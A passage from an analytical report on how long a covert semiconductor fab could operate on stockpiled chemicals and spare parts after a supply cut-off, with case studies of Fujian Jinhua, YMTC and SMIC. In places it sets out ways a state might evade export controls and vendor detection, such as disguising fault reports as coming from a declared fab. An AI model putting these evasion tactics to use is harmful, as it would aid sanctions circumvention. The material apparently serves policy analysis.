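| Compared with 19.2 m³ of photoresist | 28 times as much | 63 times as much |

Suppliers commonly ship slurry in one-cubic-metre plastic tanks. The stock would fill 540 to 1,215 of these tanks. Stacked two high, they would cover 320 to 730 square metres, not counting aisles. The slurry would need mild heating in winter and a way to stir it in the tanks.

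Buying concentrate would save space. Ecolab's *Chemical Mechanical Planarization Silica Sol Abrasives* lists a product that is 30% silica. According to the Air Liquide patent, tungsten slurries typically contain 1–6% abrasive, so a tonne of the concentrate could make ten tonnes of slurry at 3%. If the fab could dilute every slurry tenfold, the two-year stock would shrink to between 54 and 122 cubic metres. The real saving would be smaller because some slurries for silicon dioxide already contain a lot of abrasive, such as the 25% slurry that Crawford and colleagues tested.

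Polishing pads are easier to store. A pad is a polyurethane disc a few millimetres thick, which a diamond-studded tool scrapes to keep it rough. With 125,000 polishing steps a month and an assumed life of 500 wafers per pad, the fab would use 250 pads a month, or 6,000 over two years. Stacked flat, they would occupy little more than 10 cubic metres. The glue on the back may age before the polyurethane does. The soft sponge brushes that scrub wafers after polishing usually arrive damp, so the fab must keep them from drying out or growing mould.

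The slurry, pad and diamond disc also have to suit each other. 3M, which makes such discs, recommends testing each disc with the pad, wafer and slurry it will be used with. If a fab replaced an expired slurry with one it made itself, it might have to requalify the entire combination.

### Acids, solvents and developer

Cleaning liquids are by far the largest purchase by weight. At Boyd's rate, the reference fab would use about 1,270 tonnes of sulphuric acid a month, though the older list from Williams and colleagues implies far less. At the higher rate, a two-year stock of the acid would need about 16,500 cubic metres of tanks, more than six Olympic swimming pools. Satellites could easily spot the tanks but could not tell what was in them.

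Developer takes less space. Assuming each of the 80 lithography passes uses 50 mL, the fab needs 20 cubic metres a month. Fabs normally use tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH) at 2.38% in water, but suppliers also sell it at 25%. A two-year supply at 25% would be about 46 cubic metres, which the fab would dilute with its own pure water. Concentrated TMAH is highly toxic through the skin, so diluting it requires care.

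Most of these liquids are chemically durable, as the table sets out.

| Liquid | Change in storage | Usual way to purify it |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphuric acid | Absorbs water from the air | Absorb purified sulphur trioxide gas |
| Hydrogen peroxide | Slowly turns into water and oxygen | Resins and membranes |
| Ammonia solution | Loses gas when open | Dissolve purified ammonia gas in pure water |
| Hydrofluoric acid | Stable in suitable plastic, but attacks glass | Distillation |
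| Isopropanol | Absorbs water, and burns easily | Distillation and drying |
| TMAH developer | Weakens as it absorbs carbon dioxide | Resins or electrolysis |

Hydrogen peroxide is the hardest to store. Its containers need vents to keep the oxygen it releases from building up pressure, and a little metal contamination can make it decompose quickly. Even the stable liquids can gradually pick up metals and particles from their containers, so a ten-year-old drum of sulphuric acid may still be at full strength but too contaminated for chipmaking.

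These products differ from ordinary industrial chemicals mainly in purity. Industrial acid can contain several parts per million of iron, which is several hundred thousand times the limit of about ten parts per trillion for each metal in the best chip grades. Purity matters because a few stray metal atoms in the wrong place can make a transistor leak current, and the fab washes every wafer many times.

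A large state probably does not need to stockpile most of these liquids. The world makes more than 200 million tonnes of sulphuric acid a year, mainly for fertiliser, and the reference fab would use less than 0.01% of that. Ammonia, peroxide and isopropanol are also common industrial products. The state could purify them in a plant beside the fab or at an existing chemical works. As long as that plant ran, these liquids would not limit how long the fab could operate.

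The hard part is reaching chip-grade purity reliably. The plant needs tanks and pipes lined with very clean plastics, fine filters, purification resins, and instruments that can detect metals at parts per trillion. Some of this equipment wears out and may come from abroad. When Japan restricted hydrogen fluoride exports in 2019, Samsung still had to test substitutes, despite South Korea's large chemical industry.

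High-purity production can also be concentrated in a few firms even when the raw material is common. Zafar (2026) reported in *Hydrofluoric Acid Prices Climb* that Formosa Daikin, a Taiwanese-Japanese joint venture, dominated the market for the acid as prices rose in July. A state that wanted a hidden supply would do best to build the purification plant early and test the plant's products in a declared fab.

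Domestic supply would avoid border checks but still leave traces. At Boyd's rate, sulphuric acid alone would require about 50 tanker lorries a month, each carrying 25 tonnes. The fab would also have to treat the used acid or send it away. Recycling it on site would reduce both deliveries and waste, but would require another purification plant. A smaller state without a chemical industry would have to import the liquids or build the tanks.

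### Precursors: a few kilograms that must stay dry

Precursors for metal films often contain a metal atom surrounded by organic groups. The molecule has to evaporate easily and then decompose on the hot wafer, so designers cannot make it too stable. Some also decompose slowly in the container, especially when the machine keeps them warm to produce vapour.

Moisture is the more common threat. Trimethylaluminium, which deposits aluminium oxide, catches fire in air and reacts violently with water. The amide compounds of titanium, zirconium and hafnium also react with water, leaving oxide particles that can block valves and land on wafers. Suppliers ship these chemicals in sealed steel containers under dry, oxygen-free gas. A tiny leak could spoil contents that would otherwise have lasted for years.

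Cobalt compounds that contain carbon monoxide groups can be less stable, and some need refrigeration. Simple chlorides such as titanium tetrachloride and hafnium tetrachloride last very well if kept dry. Titanium tetrachloride is also an ordinary industrial chemical, used to make white pigment and titanium metal. Tetraethyl orthosilicate (TEOS), a common liquid precursor for silicon dioxide, keeps well in a dry container.

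The quantity of metal in the finest films is tiny. A layer of hafnium oxide 2 nm thick on a 300 mm wafer weighs about 1.4 mg. Making it from a common hafnium amide takes at least 2.7 mg of precursor. If only 5% of the precursor ends up in the film, the fab uses 54 mg per wafer:

**54 mg × 5,000 wafers = 270 g a month, or about 6.5 kg over 24 months.**

A real chip has fins and trenches that increase its surface area, so the figure may be several times higher, but the stock would still fit in a cupboard. Thicker films need much more. If the silicon dioxide on each wafer totalled 2 micrometres and 10% of the TEOS reached the film, the fab would use about 54 kg of TEOS a month, or 1.3 tonnes in two years, enough to fill seven or eight ordinary drums.

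Published shelf lives for the more delicate metal compounds are scarce. A compound with a 12-month shelf life that was two months old at the cut-off would last another 10 months. Chemists could extend this by distilling the aged liquid to remove decomposition products, or by making fresh precursor from a stored chloride. The fab needs only grams or kilograms, which a well-equipped laboratory could handle, but the laboratory would have to match commercial purity and the fab would have to requalify the precursor.

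### The drain on Korean stocks during the 106-day war

The 106-day US–Iran war of 2026 tested South Korea's reserves of chip materials. In her June article on suppliers' depleted stocks, Lillian Chen listed precursors and specialty gases among the inputs whose supply the war had strained. This added to the solvent shortage and the helium shock.

Carbon dioxide was another weak point. Fabs dissolve it in rinsing water to prevent static electricity, and use it under high pressure to dry delicate structures without collapsing them. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up CO₂ buying as supplies tighten*, relayed a late-June report by The Elec that South Korea's stocks of the high-purity gas had fallen below normal buffer levels. Mujtaba (2026), in *CO2 Shortage Threatens Advanced Semiconductor Supply*, traced the shortage to refineries that had reduced output because their crude oil supplies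 were uncertain. The gas is a by-product of refining, so supplies can fall even when demand rises.

The description "below normal" leaves unclear how many weeks of carbon dioxide remained, and public figures for precursor stocks are just as scarce. There is better evidence on output, and like Chiang's July report, it suggests there was no large cut. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times examined the April–June results of five listed companies that supply materials to Samsung and SK Hynix. It reported that makers of materials such as gases and etching liquids had shipped more as the memory market boomed. Some of those shipments may have refilled customers' stores, but the increase would be hard to explain if the fabs had cut production sharply.

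Prices kept rising after the war. Monica Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging*, listed electronic-grade chemicals and tungsten hexafluoride among the materials whose prices rose in August. She attributed the increases to strong demand for advanced chips as well as to the conflict and Chinese export controls.

South Korea's fabs could draw on their suppliers' stocks as well as their own, and deliveries never stopped completely, whereas a hidden fab would have only what the state had put in its warehouse. That warehouse could easily hold more precursors and carbon dioxide per wafer than Korean industry had in reserve, because the quantities are small and carbon dioxide keeps indefinitely in a sound cylinder. But the planners would have to order well ahead. In July, *AI chip complexity stretches electronic materials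 order windows to six months* (Wang, 2026) reported a warning from Qnity, an American materials company and DuPont spinoff, that order windows for electronic materials had stretched to half a year.

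## Spare parts and servicing: what wears out and what breaks without warning

Planners can estimate how much photoresist or acid a fab will use from the number of wafers it processes. The need for spare parts is harder to predict because, although some parts wear at a steady rate and are replaced on a schedule, others run for years and then fail without warning. Repairs also require people who can find the fault, fit a new part and adjust the machine afterwards, and many of those people work for the company that built the machine.

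### Parts that wear on a schedule

In an etching machine, the plasma etches the chamber as well as the wafer. A focus ring, often made of quartz or silicon, surrounds the wafer and keeps the plasma uniform up to the wafer's edge, and liners protect the chamber walls. Engineers measure the life of these parts in RF hours, the hours that radio-frequency power sustains a plasma. Tuguan Semiconductor's *Fused Quartz*, a catalogue page from a supplier of replacement parts, gives approximate lives for quartz rings. The last column of the table assumes the plasma is on half the time.

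| Process | Life of a quartz ring | Rings per chamber in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Metal etching | 100–200 RF hours | 44–88 |
| Silicon etching | 200–400 RF hours | 22–44 |
| Silicon dioxide etching | 300–600 RF hours | 15–29 |
| Deposition | 500–1,000 hours | 9–18 |

If each wafer goes through 120 etching steps with two minutes of plasma each, the whole reference fab would accumulate 20,000 RF hours a month, or 480,000 in two years. At 200 to 600 hours per ring, it would use 800 to 2,400 rings. Their boxes would fill at most about 20 cubic metres.

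Fabs can extend these intervals somewhat. The equipment maker SPTS (2021) describes how the American chipmaker Skyworks lengthened the average time between chamber cleans from 200 RF hours to 550–600, partly through better cleaning and maintenance procedures. On one older etching machine, improvements extended the life of an aluminium electrode from the conventional 500 RF hours to 1,200. A 7 nm process tolerates fewer particles and less drift than the processes in these examples, so the reference fab would probably gain less.

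Cleaning also makes parts last longer. According to Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning*, staff can run an oxygen plasma for 20 to 30 minutes after every 10 RF hours without opening the chamber. For a more thorough cleaning, they open it and wipe it down, or swap in clean parts and wash the old ones elsewhere. Many fabs send dirty parts to outside contractors, but a hidden fab would need its own cleaning shop.

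Even a perfect spare part disturbs the process for a while. A presentation at the 2024 Future Memory Storage conference showed that the etching rate fell after engineers cleaned a chamber and replaced its liners, then gradually rose. The liners were coated with yttrium oxide, which takes up fluorine from the plasma. The engineers therefore had to vary the etching time according to how long ago they had changed the liners. A hidden fab would need spare test wafers for such adjustments.

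A lithography laser's service schedule depends on how many pulses of light it fires. Each pulse comes from an electrical discharge between two electrodes in a gas-filled chamber, and each discharge erodes the electrodes slightly. Cymer, which ASML owns, used to service its immersion lasers every 30 billion pulses. (Immersion scanners, the most advanced DUV lithography machines, print through a film of water to get finer patterns.) That meant a service every seven to eight months in a busy fab, until a new chamber design extended the interval to 40 billion pulses, though only for customers of Cymer's service programme (Cymer, 2017).

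Gigaphoton's *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* reports that new electrodes extend the chamber's life from 60 to 70 billion pulses. It also reports that a new optical design extends the life of the line-narrowing module, which restricts the light to a very narrow band of wavelengths, from 60 to 110 billion pulses.

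Cymer's old schedule implies about 4 billion pulses a month. The table applies that rate to the reference fab's six lasers, which might fire less because their scanners run well below top speed.

| Laser module or service | Interval in pulses | Interval in months | Needed for six lasers over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymer service, older design | 30 billion | 7.5 | 19 |
| Cymer service, newer design | 40 billion | 10 | 14 |
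| Gigaphoton chamber, newer design | 70 billion | 17.5 | 8 |
| Gigaphoton line-narrowing module, newer design | 110 billion | 27.5 | 5 |

With the older Cymer design and no spares, one of the six lasers would come due for service roughly every five weeks, and all six would be overdue within eight months. An overdue laser keeps running for a while, but its output becomes less stable.

Public maintenance schedules for vacuum pumps, filters and seals are harder to find, and the intervals depend heavily on the process, so the figures here are rough. A pump on a clean process can run for several years between overhauls, while one that draws powder out of a deposition machine may need maintenance within months. Liquid filters often last from a few months to a year. Staff usually replace the seals on an etching chamber when they thoroughly clean it, because plasma attacks the rubber.

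### Which spares age in storage

Many of the parts that wear fastest in use, such as quartz rings, silicon electrodes and ceramic liners, will keep indefinitely if nobody breaks or contaminates them. Rubber, grease and batteries age even in storage. The figures below are typical guidelines across industry and may not hold for particular chipmaking machines.

| Spare | Typical storage life | What changes |
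|---|---|---|
| Quartz, silicon and ceramic parts | No practical limit | Nothing, if clean and intact |
| Polyurethane seals | About 5 years | Moisture breaks down the polymer |
| Nitrile rubber seals | About 7 years | Oxygen and ozone harden the rubber |
| Silicone and fluorocarbon seals | About 10 years | The same, but more slowly |
| Ordinary greases | 2 to 5 years | Oil separates from the thickener |
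| Lithium backup batteries | About 10 years | Slow loss of charge |
| Lead-acid batteries | About 6 months between charges | Crystals form on the plates |

Inspection can often extend the shelf life of stored seals by a few years. Etching chambers mostly use fluorinated rubber seals, which keep especially well, so loose seals would not limit a two-year run. Seals inside a spare pump or valve are easier to overlook. Some circuit boards contain capacitors that deteriorate after years without power, though technicians can often restore them by raising the voltage slowly.

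In older control computers, a small, inexpensive battery preserves settings while the power is off. If it fails during a shutdown and nobody has backed up the settings, the fab may lose calibration data that took an engineer days to produce.

### Failures that nobody can schedule

Motors, sensors, valves and electronics often fail at random. Suppose engineers expect a certain valve to fail six times in 24 months, counting every machine that uses it. The actual number could be three or eleven. If failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate, the number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability that *s* spares are enough is

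**P = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^s/s!)**

where λ is the expected number of failures. With λ = 6, six spares are enough only 61% of the time, while ten are enough about 96% of the time.

Ten spares of each part would still be far too few if the fab depended on 1,000 such parts. On average, the spares would run out for about 43 of them, and the chance that none ran out would be practically zero. For a 95% chance that no part runs out, the spares for each part need a 99.995% chance of lasting (0.95^(1/1,000)). That takes 18 spares of each part, so the state would have to buy 18,000 spares to cover about 6,000 expected failures.

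Parts that rarely fail need an even larger margin of spares relative to expected use. The next table shows how many spares give the same 95% chance that all 1,000 parts last.

| Expected failures of each part | Spares of each part | Spares per expected failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 18 | 3 |
| 60 | 92 | 1.5 |

This is expensive because some of the parts that rarely fail, such as lenses and the stages that move wafers under them, are among the most costly. The assumption of 1,000 parts is also low. According to *Photolithography Control System* (2024), a lithography machine has thousands of sensors and actuators and tens of thousands of parts, and failures are not uncommon. Software corrects some failures automatically, while others need a field engineer.

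Ordinary fabs avoid most of this expense because vendors hold spares for many customers at once. ASML's *Customer Support* advertises that the company fulfils more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours, from stores near its customers' machines. If a part is expected to fail 0.1 times in each of 100 fabs, a shared store needs 24 spares to reach the confidence level used in the table. If each fab kept its own spares, they would need 300 in total. A hidden fab loses the benefit of sharing unless it can draw on the stores of declared fabs.

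Failures are not always independent, either. A power cut can damage several machines at once, and spare valves may come from the same faulty batch as the ones they replace. Machines also tend to fail more often as they age. For parts affected in these ways, even 18 spares might not be enough.

### Getting by without a spare

If the fab runs out of a spare part, engineers may be able to take one from another machine. The reference fab's six scanners each print about 90 wafers an hour. Four could do the same work at 137 an hour, which modern machines can manage, so engineers could strip two for parts without reducing output. This works only if the machines are the same type. A six-scanner fab might have just one or two scanners for a particular group of layers, and many parts from a KrF machine would not fit an ArF immersion machine.

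A state could also buy extra scanners to dismantle. Each would provide at least one spare of almost every part, including parts that the planners would not have thought to order. For parts with 0.1 expected failures, three donor machines would provide the three spares listed in the table. In China, for example, three would be less than 1% of the country's ASML immersion scanners, whose number 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts at about 343.

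Repair reduces the number of spares needed. If technicians can repair half of all failed parts, a part that fails six times needs only three replacements on average, and 12 spares are enough instead of 18. Technicians can often replace a burnt-out component on a circuit board or fit new bearings to a pump, but they are less likely to be able to restore a damaged lens coating.

Running the fab more slowly uses fewer laser pulses and RF hours, so parts whose life is limited by those last longer. But seals, batteries and much of the electronics age whether or not the machine is producing wafers. Frequent stops and starts can make some parts fail sooner, because they repeatedly heat up and cool down.

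Simple parts can realistically be made locally. Tuguan Semiconductor, for example, makes replacement quartz rings from ordinary two-dimensional drawings. Scanner optics are far harder to copy. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP about China's purchases of chipmaking machines, notes that ASML gets its lenses and mirrors from a single company, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany. ASML has warned that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not supply it for a long period.

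China is still trying to build complete machines. A news report carried by Euronext said the country planned to make five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025. According to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, analysts at the bank UBS expect volume production in two to five years. Even then, Chinese parts might not fit an ASML machine, but their suppliers would have learned skills that help with repairs.

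### What the vendor's engineers do

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, lists a broad range of services that vendors provide to their customers, because its sponsors want to restrict them all. According to 虎嗅网's summary, servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, fault diagnosis, software and firmware upgrades, training and help with adjusting the process, whether on site or remotely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026. In late November, Congress was still discussing whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, with votes expected around mid-December.

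A fab's own staff can do much of this work, such as changing a focus ring, replacing a filter and running the scanner's routine checks with reference wafers. Calibration becomes harder after someone replaces a wafer stage, a sensor or part of the optics. The new part never behaves exactly like the old one, so engineers have to measure the difference and correct for it, often with special instruments and the vendor's diagnostic software.

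The main concern is overlay, or how accurately each printed layer lines up with those beneath it. A 7 nm process allows an error of only a few nanometres, which is harder to achieve with the repeated exposures that a fab without EUV needs. A scanner that has drifted too far for the finest layers can still print coarser ones, so engineers would keep the most accurate scanners for the finest layers.

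Software does not wear out, and a fab can keep using an old version, but licences are a greater worry. Vendors may protect diagnostic tools with keys that expire or work on only one computer, so a replacement computer could be useless without a new key. A careful planner would copy the software, keep spare computers and test whether the machines still run when the clock passes a licence's expiry date.

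Remote support helps vendors recognise a fault they have already seen at another customer's fab. An undeclared fab could hardly send the vendor its machine records, which might reveal the machine's identity or location. Its engineers could instead train on identical machines in a declared fab and ask the vendor about a fault as if it had happened there.

Some Chinese fabs already get parts and engineering help from outside the vendor. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which relays a Financial Times investigation, describes a trade in wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems, some of them taken from machines dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install and calibrate the parts. These fabs were trying to upgrade their scanners, which is harder than maintaining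 them, but ASML could still provide basic maintenance at the time.

### How long a scanner works without its maker

Predictions of what would happen if servicing stopped range from almost no effect to collapse. In August 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Netherlands would let some of ASML's licences for maintenance and spare parts lapse at the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that ASML's scanners in China might become inoperable by 2025 without maintenance and new parts. That prediction was never properly tested, because ASML was still providing basic maintenance, according to the later account of Chinese upgrades.

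Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, says that others would start servicing ASML's machines in China as soon as the company left, according to Guancha's *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (2026), a Chinese account of a November event. He adds that this has already happened to some of ASML's peers, and that the fabs using their machines still operate normally. Fouquet has a strong interest in making this argument, since a complete ban on sales and servicing would cut ASML's revenue by 14–15%, according to a Bank of America estimate reported by 虎嗅网.

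People who favour restrictions have an interest in the opposite conclusion. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, urges limits on ASML's servicing in China because it expects the country's several hundred DUV machines to print millions of advanced chips. TrendForce, which has less at stake, also writes that installed machines need long-term support from their makers (its *USMCA Enters Annual Review* compares the existing and proposed rules).

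The House Select Committee concludes that fabs need a continuing relationship with toolmakers to keep their production lines commercially competitive. A hidden fab would not have to compete, so it could accept a yield of 30% or a scanner that sits idle two days a week, either of which would ruin a commercial chipmaker.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how quickly an unserviced DUV scanner loses accuracy or breaks down. The laser intervals suggest that a fab without spare modules would lose capacity within months. With spare modules, trained engineers and a donor machine, a decline over one to three years seems more likely than a sudden stop. That range is a judgement, and the decline could take longer in a state with hundreds of similar machines and an active repair trade. The record of fabs that have lost their vendors, such as Fujian Jinhua and YMTC, is better evidence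 than either side's statements.

A fab that relied on EUV machines could not run as long. These machines make light by firing a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and tin gradually builds up on the mirror that collects the light. The mirror and the droplet generator need regular replacement. The machine works in a vacuum, so for some repairs engineers must open it, clean it and pump it out again. Far fewer people outside ASML know how to do this work. A Chinese programme would also have no declared EUV fleet to strip for parts, and UBS does not expect a viable Chinese alternative within a decade.

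### Waiting for parts

A state that started stockpiling spare parts now would have to join a long queue. *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that chipmakers' rapid investment in new fabs had led to shortages of specialised components. The wait for critical parts is 40 months at the longest, so one ordered in September 2026 might not arrive until January 2030.

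Complete machines can arrive sooner. In August, TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026) gave waits of 12 to 24 months for some types of equipment. In 2022, shortages of lenses, valves and pumps stretched waits for key machines to 18 months, according to SemiMedia's *Nikkei* (2022). Two months later, SemiMedia's *Semiconductor equipment lead time extended to 18 to 30 weeks* (2022) put the waits at 18 to 30 months, although its headline gives weeks, up from three to six months before the pandemic.

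Because the scarcest parts take so long to arrive, a state would have to order them years before the cut-off, but it would have to leave the photoresist until the last few weeks. If the parts came late, the state would have to postpone the cut-off or start with gaps in its stock, and any photoresist it had already bought would age in the meantime.

A sudden cut-off would be worse for a state that had planned to collect its spares gradually. The state could take parts from the storerooms of its declared fabs, but those fabs normally rely on next-day deliveries and may hold few of the parts that rarely fail. If a part has a 40-month wait, the only quick way to get one could be to dismantle a machine the state already owns.

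## Fabs that lost their suppliers: Fujian Jinhua, YMTC, SMIC and Mikron

Since 2018, export controls and sanctions have cut several chipmakers off from suppliers they depended on. Fujian Jinhua, a new memory-chip maker in China, was expected to stop within months. YMTC and SMIC in China and Mikron in Russia already had fabs in production when suppliers left, and all three still make chips. None of the four lost every supplier, so a fab relying only on its stock would probably not last as long.

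### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua had built a $6 billion plant on China's south-east coast to make DRAM. The United States accused it of stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American competitor. On 29 October 2018, the US Department of Commerce put Jinhua on a list that effectively barred it from buying American goods, software and technology (Caixin Global, 2018). A US judge cleared the company of the criminal charges in 2024, the South China Morning Post reported.

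Jinhua's pilot line was the same size as the reference fab. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) puts the line's output at 5,000 usable 300 mm wafers a month. The company was a few months from a deadline to begin full-scale production of about 60,000 wafers a month.

Jinhua lost its vendors' engineers almost immediately. Applied Materials' staff packed up on the day of the announcement, and two other American toolmakers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, recalled theirs. ASML's people left within days, abandoning work on a second assembly line. UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that was developing Jinhua's manufacturing process, suspended its work on 31 October.

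In late November, the Beijing toolmaker Naura was still shipping equipment to Jinhua, and lorries were still bringing ammonia and other chemicals for tests. Jinhua was also trying to buy machines from Japan and South Korea.

It is unclear when Jinhua stopped production. Bloomberg describes silent factories in November but also reports that Jinhua intended to keep producing. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* cites a Financial Times report, apparently from January 2019, that production would halt by March because imported materials were running out. If that forecast was right, the line ran for about four months after the ban. With a three-month cycle time, it could have finished only the wafers already on the line and those started in the first month or so.

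Four months is at the short end of the range for photoresist used within its labelled life, but this may be a coincidence. Neither article says how much material Jinhua held or which material was running out. Jinhua was also losing the engineers who knew its process. By the time of the Financial Times report, more than 200 of the roughly 300 UMC had sent were back in Taiwan.

The fab seems to have stayed shut for more than three years. In December 2022, *Huawei leading China chip dream revival* (Manners, 2022) relayed a Nikkei report that construction had resumed at the plant. According to *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* (Lu), Nikkei also reported that Huawei engineers had arrived to help restart production and that the plant was being refitted for logic chips.

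Jinhua has since made memory chips too. TechInsights' *JHICC CA4S8G16V 8Gb DDR4 Memory Functional Analysis* (2025) examined a DRAM chip that Jinhua made with a 25 nm process. According to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, the fab has also become an important place for Chinese firms to test new chipmaking equipment and materials on a working line.

### YMTC

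Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), based in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the type of memory used in phones and solid-state drives. New US rules on supplying advanced Chinese fabs took effect on 12 October 2022. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam stopped selling the company equipment for chips with 128 or more layers of memory cells and stopped servicing its existing machines. ASML told its American employees to stop supporting customers anywhere in China.

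The American toolmakers began withdrawing their people that same week, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* put the number at dozens of technical staff. The rules also applied to American citizens who worked for Chinese chipmakers, and TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) reported that YMTC let a number of core employees resign. In December, the United States added YMTC to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, with a presumption that it would refuse licences for any goods covered by its export rules.

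YMTC had been preparing for this since 2019. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 analysis by a Washington think tank, describes more than 800 staff working full time to remove American products from the company's supply chain. YMTC also tried to buy directly from the foreign companies that supplied American toolmakers. It scored suppliers on geopolitical risk based on where their components came from, and sent engineers to verify the origins they reported, according to Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war*.

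In the weeks before the rules took effect, YMTC tried to buy all the American equipment and spare parts it could. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had confirmed how much YMTC obtained.

Monthly output figures for the period after the cut are hard to find, and forecasts are the best substitute. The research firm TrendForce first expected YMTC's output, measured in bits of memory, to grow by 60% in 2023. It lowered this forecast to 18% growth and then to a 7% decline, according to a release copied by TechPowerUp. Even if output fell, a lack of parts may not have been the only reason, because buyers outside China were moving their orders to other suppliers.

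CSIS reports that YMTC had to abandon plans for a 232-layer chip, perhaps only temporarily. *Tech war* (Pan, 2023) reports that YMTC was also urgently seeking Chinese replacements for parts in its Lam machines, including the electrostatic chucks that hold the wafer in place during etching and deposition. One source described the effort as a matter of life or death. A careful company would look for replacements well before it used its last spare, so the timing is only weak evidence that YMTC had about a year's worth of some parts.

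Production later grew. TrendForce relayed an estimate of nearly 130,000 wafers a month, made when YMTC was planning to reach 150,000 by 2025. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the first two fabs were running at their full capacity of about 160,000. Evertiq (2026) cited Reuters' sources for a figure of around 200,000. China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026) reported that YMTC's second-quarter shipments were 22% higher than a year earlier and made up 14% of the world total. The company was also mass-producing chips with 267 layers.

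CSIS cites press reports that attribute the recovery to subsidies, Dutch and Japanese equipment, American machines bought earlier, and better Chinese tools. Lam's direct sales to its main NAND customer in China seem to have ended. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) quotes Lam's chief financial officer as saying that this customer, which he did not name, disappeared from Lam's sales in 2023.

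YMTC's next fab should depend less on foreign vendors. It is due to start production by the end of 2026, with more than half of its equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware.

YMTC's experience is more relevant to the reference fab's etching and deposition machines than to its lithography scanners. Making NAND depends heavily on etching and deposition, where Lam and Applied Materials are strong, so YMTC has had to cope with missing parts in those machines. But its lithography is less demanding than that of a 7 nm logic fab, so we can learn little from its survival about how long an unserviced scanner could align the finest layers.

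### SMIC

SMIC is the best match for the reference fab because it makes 7 nm-class chips without EUV. It lost access to suppliers gradually, and CSIS describes large gaps in each round of controls.

| Date | New restriction | What SMIC could still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | US licences presumed denied for items "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below | Most DUV-based production equipment, because it can also make older chips |
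| After August 2021 | US licences for the most advanced fabs typically denied | Foreign equipment, and American goods for other fabs |
| October 2022 | Ban on American equipment, parts and servicing for advanced fabs | Equipment and parts from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| July to September 2023 | Japanese and Dutch licence requirements | Less advanced DUV machines, and Dutch deliveries already licensed, until January 2024 |

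The first round of US export restrictions had little effect on SMIC's purchases. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the United States approved 188 licences for sales to the company, worth nearly $42 billion.

SMIC had already begun to stockpile. In 2020, Nikkei Asia reported that the company was buying more equipment than it needed that year and more than a year's worth of consumable parts. SMIC had also joined other Chinese chipmakers in setting up a central warehouse for such parts. Nikkei Asian Review's *China Chipmakers Speed Up Effort to Cut Reliance on US Supplies* reported that Chinese chipmakers held several years' worth of some supplies from companies such as Applied Materials.

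Chinese firms rushed to stockpile again in 2023, before Japan and the Netherlands tightened their export rules. Some had filled several warehouses with equipment, parts and materials, according to Thubron's *Chinese companies are filling warehouses with chipmaking equipment*. Later that year, Tom's Hardware's *SMIC Stockpiles Raw Materials Ahead of Possible U.S. Sanctions* suggested that SMIC might have been stockpiling because it feared new restrictions or expected more orders for Huawei phone chips.

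These reports rely mostly on anonymous sources and give no figure in months for photoresist, slurry or gases. Their specific figures, more than a year and several years, are for parts and toolmakers' supplies, many of which keep well.

SMIC used its existing machines to make more advanced chips. Industry sources told CSIS that a fab could sometimes reuse more than 90% of its equipment when it moved between neighbouring generations. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022. The American machinery it used for the chip in Huawei's 2023 phone had arrived before the October 2022 ban, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by Fortune (2024).

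New supplies also kept arriving. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same two months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. Those figures exclude spare parts, but one of CSIS's sources said that South Korean firms were selling large quantities of them. South Korean firms also trained Chinese staff to maintain machines and run fabs.

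SMIC may have obtained some American goods through deception. CSIS's sources said that it used shell companies and partner firms to mislead American exporters. One source said that illegal diversion of materials and spare parts was rampant. Others said that third parties diverted parts but not complete machines, and CSIS had no proof either way.

A restricted fab could also use the machines in a nearby plant. According to Patel and colleagues, an automated overhead track carries wafers between two SMIC buildings, so that they work as one fab. One building is on the Entity List and makes advanced chips. The other officially makes older chips, so it can import many machines that the first cannot. The restricted building could send its wafers to those machines without anyone having to move the machines. Vendors might even service the machines, believing that they were used only for older chips.

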